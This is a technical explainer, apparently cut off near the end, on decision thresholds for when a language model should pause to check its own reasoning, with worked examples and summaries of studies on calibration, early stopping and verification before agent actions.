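# When a language model should stop and check its own reasoning: thresholds on the probability of error, and the limits of fixed confidence cut-offs

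## The decision to interrupt reasoning and check it

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Given a mathematics problem or a programming task, most current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. At any point, the model can stop to reread and revise that reasoning. Such a check uses computation. It sometimes finds a mistake, more often finds nothing, and occasionally replaces a correct line with a wrong one, so the model needs a rule, called a trigger, for when to check. A common trigger starts a check when the probability the model assigned to its own words drops below a fixed level. This takes little extra computation because the model already calculates those probabilities, but it misses mistakes in words to which the model assigned a high probability.

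### How a model writes, and what a step is

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each new position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for" and a pretend vocabulary of four words: "all" gets 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even before the draw. For the same opening, the probability of "all" rises to 0.59 at a temperature of 0.5, and to 0.95 at 0.1.

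The model uses its own earlier output to calculate probabilities in the same way it uses the user's question. A wrong line therefore affects the probability of everything after it, and a continuation that agrees with that line can be very probable.

A step is one unit of written reasoning, usually a sentence or a paragraph, that can be right or wrong. For example, a model might be asked for the average speed of a car that drives out at 60 km/h and returns over the same road at 40 km/h. It writes that the car has two speeds, that the average of 60 and 40 is 50, and that the average speed is therefore 50 km/h. The correct answer is 48 km/h, because the car spends more time at the lower speed. If the road is 120 km long, the trip out takes two hours and the trip back takes three, so the car covers 240 km in five hours. The length of the road doesn't affect the average.

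*CAP-CoT* (2026), a paper on prompting, includes an example of the same mistake, in which a car travels 100 miles at 50 mph and another 100 at 25 mph. The plain average of the two speeds is 37.5 mph, but the true average speed is about 33.3 mph. The example is useful because a reader new to the field can see the mistake, and because the wrong step reads well and contains no arithmetic error, though the problem is much too easy to challenge a current model.

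### What a check can be

*Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) lists the usual ways a model checks its reasoning: re-reading earlier steps, recalculating, testing a claim on a concrete case, reconsidering an assumption, or reaching the answer by a different path. A model can also backtrack by deleting the last step or two and rewriting them, or run a short program if it has access to tools.

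These checks differ a good deal in which errors they can catch. Recalculating (60 + 40)/2 gives 50 again, even with a calculator. Backtracking may well repeat the mistake, since the same model is continuing from the same text. Trying a road of 120 km exposes the mistake immediately.

Models trained to reason at length already check themselves often, without an outside trigger. In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 label the steps that four such models wrote on four sets of competition mathematics problems. Often, about a third or more of the steps commented on or revised the model's own reasoning. This share was highest on MATH500, one of the easier sets, so it does not rise with difficulty. The labels distinguished "rethinks", which change the strategy, from "rechecks", which verify an earlier result. About 85–95% of the rechecks confirmed that result.

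Long and colleagues conclude that models overuse checking. They may be right, but the percentage alone isn't enough to show it. If one recheck in ten catches a mistake that would have ruined the answer, all ten may be worth doing, depending on how much computation a check takes and how much harm a mistake would do.

### Stopping to answer, to give up, or to check

Researchers interrupt a model's reasoning for different purposes, which are easy to confuse because they involve the same signals and much of the same mathematics.

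Stopping to answer means ending the reasoning because it is already good enough. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a method into four parts: the points at which it checks the reasoning, a signal computed at those points (confidence, entropy, or agreement among trial answers), a rule that turns the signal into a decision, and an intervention. The intervention is typically a marker that closes the reasoning and makes the model answer.

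The rule should compare the probability that the current answer is right with the probability that the final answer will be right. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, give the example of two lines of reasoning that each have a 50% chance of ending in a right answer. The current answer has a 75% chance of being right in the first and a 25% chance in the second. Stopping now therefore raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first case and lowers it by 25 in the second, but a forecast of the final result is the same for both.

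They also produced such a gap experimentally. At 90 points where a small reasoning model held a correct answer, they inserted a sentence saying there was an earlier error and giving a wrong answer. The model was correct in only 32.2% of cases when forced to answer immediately, but in 93.6% when allowed to continue reasoning.

On one benchmark, even a stopping rule with access to the answer key raised accuracy by only 1.8 points on the smaller of two models and 2.5 on the larger, while using 39% fewer tokens. Stopping to answer therefore mainly saves tokens, whereas a check uses extra tokens to try to improve accuracy.

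A model can also stop reasoning to give up, either by declining to answer or by handing the problem to a person or a stronger model. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a value to giving up and have the model quit when its chance of eventual success falls below that value. For example, if giving up is worth 0.3 and the chance of success is 0.2, the model should quit. They prove that if the chance of success is known exactly, this rule never does worse on average than always finishing. In practice, they estimate the chance from the model's internal state. On a set of olympiad problems, the small model Phi-3 got 16% right when it answered everything. When it gave up on 90% of the attempts, 64% of the remaining answers were right, compared with 34% for the best competing methods.

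*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) uses a single score, tracked through the reasoning, to decide both when to answer and when to give up. The model answers once the score has stayed well above its slow-moving trend for long enough, and gives up once the score has kept falling.

When a model stops to check its reasoning, it goes back over its steps, perhaps changes one, and then continues the same attempt. It can do this again later. Nguyen and colleagues' list of parts still applies, with the check as the intervention at the end. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) makes this change to an earlier method, which discarded an attempt when confidence dipped. The new method uses the dip as a cue to review the reasoning.

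The decision to stop and answer depends on whether the present answer is right and whether more reasoning would improve it. The decision to give up depends on whether the final answer will be right. The decision to check depends on whether something already written is wrong, and on what the check would do about it. For example, a model halfway through a very hard proof might have made no mistakes so far and have a 20% chance of finishing. It may have good reason to give up, but it has no error to find. All three decisions involve comparing the value of two actions given the evidence so far, and in simple cases the model should switch when a probability crosses some level.

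Estimating the probability of error and acting on that estimate are separate abilities, which psychologists call monitoring and control. In *The Metacognitive Monitoring Battery*, Cacioli (2026) tested how the two are related in 20 models by asking each model, after it had answered, whether to keep or withdraw its answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers 39 percentage points more often than right ones. DeepSeek R1 withdrew more than 90% of its answers, although nearly all of them were correct. Five other models kept at least 95% of their answers, whether right or wrong. Cacioli interprets these five models as cases of monitoring without control, but their behaviour is equally consistent with having no internal sign of error to act on.

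### Confidence and the probability of error

Token confidence is a score computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens it wrote. It is usually the geometric mean of those probabilities over a step, calculated by averaging their logarithms and converting the result back into a probability. Twenty tokens at 0.98 each have a token confidence of 0.98. Multiplying their probabilities would give 0.67, so long steps would score low merely because they are long. However, averaging can hide one improbable token, since nineteen tokens at 0.98 and one at 0.2 still give about 0.905.

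Another version uses entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. The four candidates for the next word after "So long and thanks for" have an entropy of 1.75 bits, close to the maximum of 2 for four options. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02 have an entropy of 0.14 bits.

Stated confidence is a percentage that the model writes when asked how sure it is. In the format that Theron (2026) uses in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, every step ends with two such figures, one for the step itself and one for all the reasoning up to that point. If a step ends with 95% and 90%, the 90%, taken at face value, means there is a one-in-ten chance that the reasoning so far contains a mistake. But the model generates these figures as text, so their accuracy has to be measured.

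Token confidence is not the probability that an answer is correct, although both range from 0 to 1. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured the token probabilities of five open models' answers to four sets of questions, changing only the text placed before each answer. Average token confidence rose from 0.149 to 0.732, even though the answers, and therefore the number correct, stayed the same.

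A trigger needs the probability of error, which is the probability that the reasoning so far contains a mistake, given everything observed. Calculating it starts with a prior probability, the estimate before considering the evidence. Suppose 20 of every 100 solutions to a type of problem contain a mistake, so the prior is 0.2, and a second calculation disagrees with the first. If that happens with 16 of the 20 mistaken solutions and 8 of the 80 sound ones, then 16 of the 24 disagreements come from mistaken solutions, and the posterior probability, the estimate after considering the evidence, is two thirds.

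A score can be a poor stand-in for this probability if it lacks calibration or discrimination. Calibration is the agreement between stated or computed probabilities and what actually happens, and discrimination is the ability to rank right steps above wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, give the standard example of a model that always reports 0.7 and is right 70% of the time, which makes it perfectly calibrated. This model has no discrimination, because its right and wrong answers get identical scores. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point in general form.

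The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one. The AUROC is the share of these bets that win. If the right answers have confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and the wrong ones have 0.7 and 0.5, the bet wins for five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

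A badly placed cut-off, the fixed level of confidence below which the model checks its reasoning, can miss every error even when the confidence scores rank every right step above every wrong one. If every right step scores 0.99 and every wrong one 0.97, the AUROC is 1, but a cut-off of 0.9 never triggers a check.

A false alarm is a check that happens when nothing was wrong. A trigger that fires on 10 of 200 sound steps has a false-alarm rate of 5%. At that rate, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 sound steps is 64%, if the alarms are independent. Lee and colleagues build their method so that a chosen limit holds over the whole run, no matter how often the score is checked. But their limit covers false movements of the score, and a score can move for good reason while the answer is wrong.

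### The car again

Suppose the model wrote "the average of 60 and 40 is 50" with every token near 0.98. The step's token confidence is 0.98, which is above the cut-off of 0.9, so the model does not check it. Because the step is wrong but above the cut-off, it is a high-confidence error. A cut-off of 0.99 would have caught it, but would also have triggered a check of every correct step written at 0.98. The token probabilities are reasonable, since 50 should follow those words, but the model should have questioned its decision to take a plain average.

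The available evidence should have triggered a check. The question gives two speeds over the same distance, which is a familiar trap, and the solution never mentions time. A second attempt that assumed a specific length for the road would have given 48. All of this bears on the probability of error, but a trigger based only on token confidence uses none of it.

The checking threshold is the probability of error above which a check is worth running. It has to depend on how much computation the check takes, how much an error would matter, and what checks do to right and wrong steps. Suppose the evidence puts the probability of error at 15%. That seems high enough if a check takes a few dozen tokens and the answer is going into a delivery schedule. It may be too low if a check takes minutes of computing and often spoils steps that were right.

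## Why the best rule for one check is a threshold on the probability of error

The checking threshold follows from three quantities.

The repair gain, b, is how much checking a wrong step raises the chance of a correct final answer. If a model that has just made a mistake reaches the right answer 10% of the time by carrying on and 40% of the time by checking, b is 0.30. The damage, h, is how much checking a correct step lowers that chance. If checking lowers the chance from 90% to 85%, h is 0.05.

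The cost of a check, c, covers computation and delay, and must be in the same units as the benefit of checking. One way to convert it is to divide the price of a check by the value of a correct answer. For example, if a check costs 10 cents and a correct answer is worth $5, c is 0.02.

The model doesn't know whether the step is wrong. It has only p, the probability of error. On average, a check adds p·b and takes away (1 − p)·h, so it pays when

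p·b − (1 − p)·h > c.

Collecting the terms in p gives p·(b + h) > c + h, and therefore

p > (c + h)/(b + h).

The right-hand side is the checking threshold. With the values above, it is 0.07/0.35, or 0.20. A step with a 15% probability of error is below the threshold. Checking it would add 4.5 percentage points and take away 4.25, for a net loss of 1.75 after deducting 2 points for the check itself. At 40%, checking would add 12 points and take away 3, for a net gain of 7 after the same deduction.

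| Repair gain b | Damage h | Cost c | Checking threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.47 |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

Even when c is zero, the threshold is 0.14 because of the damage a check can do, so the check isn't worth running on every step. The threshold reaches 1 when the repair gain is no larger than c, and the model should then never check, even if it is certain that the step is wrong.

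Higher stakes reduce c, since the same 10 cents is a smaller share of a more valuable answer. This lowers the threshold, but only as far as h/(b + h), which is the 0.14 in the second row. The step with a 15% probability of error would be worth checking only if c were below 0.0025, which means the answer would have to be worth more than $40. A step with a 10% probability of error would not be worth checking at any stakes unless the check did less damage or repaired more errors.

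### Why the rule takes this form

The expected gain from a check is a straight line in p. In the example, it rises from −0.07 when the step is certainly right to 0.28 when it is certainly wrong. The line crosses zero only once, so checking is worthwhile only above that point. A more elaborate rule, such as one that checks doubtful steps but skips the most doubtful ones, can't do better.

The line also gives the loss from a wrong decision, which is (b + h) times the distance between p and the threshold. Skipping a check at p = 0.25 loses less than two percentage points, while skipping one at p = 0.90 loses 24.5. A trigger can therefore be slightly wrong near the threshold without much harm, but it does much more harm when it gives a low probability of error to a step that is very likely wrong.

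Probability estimates need to be precise only near the threshold. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) makes this point about programs that sort cases into two classes and can leave a case undecided. If such a program decides only when the probability is above 0.8, it makes no difference whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96.

Suppose a model works on 100 problems and pauses at one step in each. The probability of error is 0.02 at 50 of these steps, 0.10 at 30 and 0.40 at 20, so about 12 of the steps are wrong. A threshold of 0.20 triggers 20 checks. Eight fall on wrong steps and 12 are false alarms, for a net gain worth 1.4 correct answers. Checking the 50 steps at 0.10 or above would give a net gain of 0.35, and checking all 100 would give a net loss of 2.8.

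So most checks can be false alarms even under the best rule. If a check did no damage and the other values stayed the same, the threshold would be 0.07, and a model would be right to run a check with a 93% chance of finding nothing.

### What the derivation assumes

The derivation treats p as a true posterior, so p has to be calibrated. If a score separates correct from incorrect reasoning well but isn't calibrated, using it as p can give almost any result.

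It also assumes that b, h and c are known and are the same for every step. In practice, an arithmetic slip may be easier to repair than a bad choice of method. If the repair gain changes from step to step, the threshold changes too.

The model has one check available, and using it doesn't affect anything else. A model with a limited budget would have to consider whether the check might be more useful at a later step.

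Finally, the model in this setup must check now or never. A real model could instead write another step and see whether a contradiction appears, which is sometimes a good reason to wait even when p is above the threshold. But waiting can also make a mistake more harmful, because later steps build on it.

The later argument still requires a true posterior and covers how close a model can get to one. It relaxes the other assumptions, so the threshold varies with the state of the reasoning.

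### Chow's rule for uncertain classifications

Engineers who built machines to read printed characters faced much the same decision. C. K. Chow derived the rule in 1957 and analysed it further in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Chow's machine computes the posterior probability of each possible character and picks the most probable one. If the probability that this choice is wrong exceeds a threshold t, the machine rejects the character and sends it for a second scan or to a person.

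The level t comes from three costs, those of a correct reading (Wc), a misreading (We) and a rejection (Wr):

t = (Wr − Wc)/(We − Wc).

If a correct reading costs nothing, a misreading costs $2 and a clerk's time costs 20 cents, then t is 0.1, and the machine should reject any character whose best reading has a probability below 0.9. This t is the checking threshold, (c + h)/(b + h), for a perfect check. A clerk who is always right repairs every misreading and never spoils a correct one, so b is 1, h is 0, and the threshold reduces to c.

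Chow also proved that the error rate cannot exceed t, since every accepted character has at most a probability t of being wrong. In the example of the 100 problems, the 80 unchecked steps contain about four errors, or 5%, well under the threshold of 20%. The threshold also determines how many extra rejections it takes to avoid one error. At t = 0.1, a slightly stricter machine avoids about one error for every ten extra rejections. Some of the characters it rejects would have been read correctly, and these rejections are the counterpart of false alarms.

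The rejection rates at different values of t are also enough to calculate the error rate, so nobody has to find the errors, which usually takes human labour. But this calculation works only if the posteriors are right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule itself no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated posteriors contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class instead.

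Chow's approach requires putting all the costs into one unit, which is often difficult. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) compare it with two approaches that don't. In one, the designer sets the highest acceptable error rate among accepted cases and rejects as few cases as possible. In the other, the designer sets the share of cases to accept and minimizes the error rate among them. They prove that all three approaches lead to the same kind of rule, which rejects cases above some level of expected loss and may decide at random for cases exactly at that level. Building such a rule requires only a correct ranking of cases by risk, because the designer can use past data to set the level.

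This result also applies to checks, except that a trigger with a limit on checks should sometimes make fewer than the limit allows. A rejected case is no longer counted, but a checked step goes back into the reasoning, and the check may have damaged it. In the 100 problems, a limit of 20 checks selects the same 20 steps as a threshold of 0.20. Using all of a limit of 30 would add ten steps chosen at random from those with a 0.10 probability of error, and the net gain would fall from 1.4 correct answers to 1.05.

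### Accepting, rejecting or paying for a reliable check

A model can often take a third option and discard the step without checking it. Doctors face a similar decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds on the probability that a patient has a disease. The doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without further tests above the higher one, and test only in between. Both thresholds depend on the reliability and risks of the test and on the benefits and risks of the treatment.

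Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for language models in *When to Trust the Cheap Check*. A method that takes few resources, such as asking another model for a rating, gives each response a score between 0 and 1. A reliable check, for example by a person or a program, takes more resources. A response can be a whole solution or a single step. The system accepts each response, rejects it, or runs the reliable check and follows its verdict, which is correct by definition.

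The aim is to minimise the sum of three terms: the share of responses sent to the reliable check, a penalty λ₁ times the share of wrong responses that the system accepts, and a penalty λ₂ times the share of right responses that it rejects. Suppose 20% of responses are wrong, λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 3.2. Accepting one wrong response then adds as much to the sum as 2/0.2 = 10 reliable checks, and rejecting one right response adds as much as 3.2/0.8 = 4.

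If the score is calibrated, the probability of error p is one minus the score. For a single response, accepting has an expected loss of 10p, rejecting has an expected loss of 4(1 − p), and checking has a loss of 1. The system should therefore accept when p is below 0.10, reject when p is above 0.75, and check in between. More generally, if a wrong acceptance is A times as bad as a check and a wrong rejection is R times as bad, the two thresholds are 1/A and 1 − 1/R. As before, the expected losses are straight lines in p, so the option with the lowest loss can change at most twice as p rises from 0 to 1.

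There may also be no middle range in which checking is best. Suppose a check counts as a loss of 1 and either kind of mistake as a loss of 1.5. At p = 0.5, guessing has an expected loss of only 0.75, so it is better than checking. The system should then accept below 0.5, reject above it, and never check.

Kiyani and colleagues also give a formula for the lowest average cost that any rule can reach with a given score. In terms of p, it is

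V = E[min{1, A·p, R·(1 − p)}],

where E means the average over all responses. For each response the system pays for the cheapest of the three actions, and V averages those payments.

By the formula, a calibrated score that never varies can lead to a much higher expected loss than one that does. If 20% of responses are wrong and the score is always 0.8, the expected loss per response is 2 for accepting and 3.2 for rejecting, so the system checks every response and V is 1. A score of 0.98 for four fifths of the responses and 0.08 for the rest can be equally well calibrated, with the same overall error rate. The system then accepts the first group, with an expected loss of 0.2 per response, and rejects the second, with an expected loss of 0.32. It checks none, and V falls to about 0.22.

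In Kiyani and colleagues' terms, the second score is sharper, meaning that it is close to 0 or 1 more often. A sharp score is useful only if it is also calibrated, because a model that is always certain has a very sharp score even if it is often wrong.

### Adjusting the thresholds from observed errors

The theorem needs a calibrated score, which few systems have. For practical use, Kiyani and colleagues propose an algorithm that starts with two rough thresholds on the score and adjusts them as results from the reliable check come in. The user sets targets for the share of wrong responses that the system accepts and the share of right responses that it rejects.

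Suppose the system may accept 15% of wrong responses, and the step size is 0.01. Whenever the reliable check exposes a wrong response, the algorithm raises the acceptance threshold by 0.0085 if the response scored above it, and lowers the threshold by 0.0015 if the response scored below it. These changes cancel out when exactly 15% of wrong responses score above the threshold. The algorithm adjusts the rejection threshold in the same way, using correct responses.

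A system that accepts a response without checking it gets no evidence of whether the response was wrong. The algorithm therefore also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the reliable check. If it samples one in ten of the high-scoring responses, it makes the corresponding adjustment ten times larger to account for the nine it didn't check.

Kiyani and colleagues prove that both error rates exceed their targets by at most a margin, whatever the questions, the model or the quality of the score. The margin shrinks slowly, so the guarantee is very weak at the scale of most experiments. With a step size of 0.05, a one-in-ten sample and 95% confidence, their formula gives a margin of about 35 percentage points after 1,000 wrong responses and 3 points after 100,000.

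The measured error rates were much closer to the targets. On the MATH set of competition problems, with both targets at 5%, the final rates were between 4.3% and 5.3% at all three difficulty levels. These runs used different step sizes for different levels, so some of the accuracy may come from tuning.

The savings depended on how informative the score was. In 4×4 Sudoku puzzles, GPT-4o-mini proposed one digit at a time, DeepSeek-Chat scored each proposal, and a program with access to the solution served as the reliable check. Checking every digit solved 44.2% of the puzzles with 5.32 reliable checks per puzzle, and relying on the score alone solved 33.6%. With both targets at 1%, the algorithm solved 43.1% with 2.87 checks per puzzle, 46% fewer than checking every digit. With both at 5%, it solved 42.1% with 2.06 checks.

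On the hardest MATH problems, the algorithm reached 60% accuracy with about 2 checks per problem, compared with 63.5% accuracy and 2.8 checks when it checked everything. The score's AUROC fell from 0.88 on the easiest of the three levels to 0.74 on the hardest, so the score was least helpful where errors were most common. The model got more than half of its answers wrong on the hardest level.

The models in these experiments are old, but the more important limitation is that the reliable check had access to the correct answer in both tasks, so it could never damage a right step. A model that rereads its own reasoning doesn't have that access. The algorithm also uses only the score, not the type of problem, so it can meet its targets on average while accepting more errors than they allow in geometry and fewer in algebra.

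### Unreliable checks and high stakes

In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study what happens when the check itself can be wrong. They consider an agent, a model that acts through software tools, deciding whether to verify a remembered fact before acting on it. In their example, the agent has a shipping address that it stored sixty days ago. It should send routine documents without checking the address, but confirm the address before sending something valuable, and decline to send the item if it can't.

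The agent can act, decline or verify. Suppose the address has a 20% chance of being wrong, declining carries a loss of 1 unit, and a check carries a loss of 0.05 units and is right 90% of the time. The check will confirm the address 74% of the time, which lowers the probability of error to 2.7%. The other 26% of the time, it will contradict the address, which raises the probability of error to 69%.

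If sending the item to a wrong address means a loss of 1 unit, the check is useless. Even after a contradiction, the expected loss from sending is 0.69, which is less than the loss of 1 from declining, so the agent sends the item whatever the check finds. If the loss from a wrong address is 10, the check is worth running. The agent's best option without it is to decline, for a loss of 1. If the agent runs the check, then sends the item after a confirmation and declines after a contradiction, its average loss falls to 0.51, including the loss from running the check.

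At a loss of 50 the check is useless again, because the agent should decline whatever the result. Even after a confirmation, the remaining 2.7% chance of error means an expected loss of 1.35.

The range of losses for which a check pays narrows quickly as the check becomes less reliable. With the same 20% chance of error and the same costs, the formulas of Wang and colleagues give these ranges:

| Check gives the right verdict | Checking pays when a wrong address costs |
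|---|---|
| always | more than 1.25, with no upper limit |
| 90% of the time | 1.7 to 34.5 |
| 70% of the time | 3.1 to 9.5 |
| 60% of the time | 4.1 to 6.4 |

A larger penalty for checking narrows the range further. For a check that is right 70% of the time, the range disappears once the penalty exceeds 0.32.

This differs from the formula at the start, where the only alternative to checking was to carry on, so higher stakes always favoured checking. Here the agent can also decline and take a fixed loss. When an error would cause a very large loss, a weak check doesn't reduce the risk enough to make acting worthwhile. The check also does less here, since it only returns a verdict and doesn't repair anything.

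Wang and colleagues draw the general lesson that a check which only produces information is valuable when some result would change what the agent does. They trace this idea to Ronald Howard's 1966 work on the value of information. The expected reduction in loss from the planned action can't measure this value, because it is always zero on average. In the shipping example, the probability of error falls to 2.7% in 74% of cases and rises to 69% in the other 26%, so the average is still 20%.

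They built this reasoning into a program that decides whether an agent may act, and tested it in ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where agents send messages and change device settings. When they varied only the size of the possible loss, the program verified 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium-loss cases and 62.8% of the high-loss cases. It allowed no harmful actions in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss allowed them in 64.2% of those cases. But in the medium-loss cases, both versions allowed harmful actions 64.2% of the time.

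In the main ToolSandbox test, the program spent 33.9% less on checks than a version that chose its checks in advance, and neither approved any harmful actions. On AppWorld, a second simulated environment, it spent 21.3% less, but the agent completed 28% of its tasks, compared with 30.5% under the other version. That test had only 100 tasks, so the difference in completion could easily be due to chance.

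One comparison by Wang and colleagues shows that the decision rule needs a true posterior probability. When the program used raw confidence figures, some recorded with the memories and some stated by a model, it ran no checks and approved harmful actions in 65.8% of cases. After the researchers calibrated the probabilities on training data, the program used the same rule, spent an average of 1.17 units per case on checks, and approved no harmful actions.

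## What a check repairs and what it breaks

To measure the repair gain and the damage, a researcher needs reasoning in which someone has already found the errors. The researcher can then run the same check after wrong steps and after right ones, and count how often the final answer is correct with and without the check. Theron did this with four open models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Phi-4, which has 14.7 billion parameters and is about twice the size of the others.

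### Locating the first wrong step

Each model attempted each of 400 or 550 mathematics problems eight times, for 15,200 attempts in all. The problems were school word problems from GSM8K and mid-level problems from MATH-500. After every step, the model stated its confidence in that step and in all its reasoning so far. Theron kept only the problems that a model solved in 15% to 85% of its attempts, since a check can't change much on a problem that the model always or never gets right.

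Claude Opus 5.5 then read each remaining attempt next to a reference solution, without seeing the confidence figures, and picked the earliest wrong step. A step that reasoned correctly from an earlier wrong number didn't count as an error. In a trial on 100 flawed solutions with known errors, Opus picked the exact step in 85 cases and came within one step in 94. It also found no error in 97 of 100 sound solutions. In the main experiment, it located a first error in 2,017 attempts and agreed with Theron on 28 of the 30 that Theron checked by hand.

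The models' stated confidence hardly changed at these errors. At the first wrong step, average confidence in the reasoning so far was 95.1% for Qwen, 97.2% for Llama, 99.2% for Mistral and 99.9% for Phi-4. In attempts without errors, the averages were 95.5%, 99.3%, 99.8% and 100%, respectively. Llama's confidence fell by ten points or more at 8.7% of its errors, but it also fell that much at 4.1% of comparable correct steps. For the other three models, drops that large occurred at no more than 1.6% of errors.

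Among steps at the same position in a solution, stated confidence distinguished on-track from off-track steps with an AUROC between 0.500 and 0.561. Treating later steps as more suspect gave 0.69 to 0.74, partly because Theron counted every step after the first error as off track.

Qwen's stated confidence in its reasoning so far was also inconsistent with its confidence in each step. If a model is 95% sure of each of four steps, assuming the earlier ones are right, it should be about 81% sure of all four together. Qwen kept giving figures near 95% for the reasoning so far, on average 9.2 points above the product of its step figures.

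### Adding a sign of doubt

Theron then cut attempts off immediately after the wrong step, replaced both confidence figures with 95%, 50% or 10%, and let the model continue. In another version, Theron kept the model's own figures and added a sentence after them stating that the step contained an error. Half the runs also included an instruction to re-examine earlier steps whenever confidence in the reasoning so far was below 50%. For comparison, Theron inserted the 95% and 10% figures after correct steps at similar positions. The models wrote 27,568 continuations in all.

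A figure of 10% is about the simplest check possible, since it gives the model no information about what might be wrong. The table shows the percentage of continuations that reached the correct answer with a figure of 95% and with one of 10%.

| Model | Told to re-examine? | After a wrong step | After a right step | Break-even probability of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | no | 21.2 → 27.5 | 92.6 → 89.1 | 35.8% |
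| Qwen2.5-7B | yes | 23.0 → 38.0 | 89.8 → 84.0 | 27.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | no | 10.6 → 20.8 | 81.8 → 68.8 | 56.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | yes | 16.6 → 32.5 | 76.2 → 53.4 | 58.9% |
| Mistral-7B | no | 4.7 → 8.4 | 69.7 → 62.1 | 67.3% |
| Mistral-7B | yes | 6.9 → 9.4 | 69.3 → 58.3 | 81.4% |
| Phi-4 | no | 2.0 → 24.5 | 93.8 → 75.7 | 44.6% |
| Phi-4 | yes | 3.5 → 38.5 | 90.3 → 81.2 | 20.5% |

Without the instruction, the low figure raised the share of correct answers by 3.7 percentage points for Mistral and up to 22.5 for Phi-4 when the preceding steps were wrong. When the steps were right, the low figure lowered that share, by as much as 22.8 points for Llama with the instruction.

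The models reconsidered right steps about as often as wrong ones. With the instruction and the 10% figure, Llama wrote phrases such as "wait" or "mistake" in 92.3% of continuations after wrong steps and 91.7% after right ones. For Phi-4, the share was 83.5% in both cases. Phi-4 usually returned to the right answer afterwards, but Llama often didn't.

Not all of the models followed the stated level either. The instruction to reconsider applied only below 50%, but Qwen reconsidered in 49.4% of continuations when the level was exactly 50%, about as often as when it was 10%.

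### The break-even point

The last column of the table is the checking threshold when the check uses no resources (c = 0), so (c + h)/(b + h) becomes h/(b + h). For Qwen with the instruction, b is 0.15 and h is 0.058, so the threshold is 0.058/0.208, or about 28%.

Theron derives the same expression for an outside monitor that flags suspicious steps. The monitor's precision (the share of its flags that fall on wrong steps) replaces the probability of error, so Theron calls the threshold the break-even precision.

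A monitor can exceed the break-even precision and still trigger many harmful checks. Suppose that, for Llama with the instruction, half of the flagged steps have a 90% probability of error and the other half have a 30% probability. Precision is then 60%, just above Llama's break-even precision of 58.9%, and the average gain is only 0.4 points per flag. The checks at 90% gain 12 points each, and those at 30% lose 11. Applying the threshold to each step separately would keep the useful checks and drop the harmful ones.

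A check with a lower break-even point isn't necessarily better. Llama's break-even point is slightly lower without the instruction, but with the instruction the check repairs more errors and also breaks more correct answers. Once the probability of error passes about 63%, the instruction gives the larger gain.

Reconsidering a step takes tokens, so c is greater than zero. If c is 0.02, the threshold for Phi-4 with the instruction rises from about 21% to 25%. For Mistral it rises from 81% to 96%, because the repair gain is only 2.5 points and c cancels most of it.

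Phi-4's low threshold is the most encouraging figure in the table but also the least certain. Phi-4 solved most of the problems too reliably for them to be useful here, which left only 25. Its correction rate was 38.5% (95% confidence interval 20.0% to 57.3%), and the damage with the instruction wasn't statistically significant. For all four models, the doubt came exactly at the first error. Theron didn't test doubt that comes several steps late, as it sometimes would with a real trigger.

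Theron also warns that if a monitor flags 5% of correct steps, there is a 22.6% chance of at least one false alarm in the five steps before an error at step six. Theron counts this as a loss of 22.6 points, which is too pessimistic, since most false alarms in the experiment didn't ruin the answer. If each of those cases had one false alarm, and it did the 22.8 points of damage measured for Llama, the loss would be about five points.

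### Reviewing every answer

Many systems have no trigger and simply ask the model to review every answer it gives. The probability of error is then the model's overall error rate on that kind of problem. Liu and Meng, in *Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (2026), describe such a review with two rates. The error correction rate, ECR, is the share of wrong answers that become right, and the error introduction rate, EIR, is the share of right answers that become wrong. If Acc is the accuracy before the review, the accuracy afterwards is

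Acc·(1 − EIR) + (1 − Acc)·ECR.

Subtracting Acc leaves a change of (1 − Acc)·ECR − Acc·EIR, which is positive when

ECR/EIR > Acc/(1 − Acc).

This is the checking threshold applied to a whole set of answers. A finished wrong answer stays wrong unless something changes it, so the repair gain b is ECR. Likewise, the damage h is EIR. If p is the error rate, 1 − Acc, the condition becomes p·b > (1 − p)·h, or p > h/(b + h).

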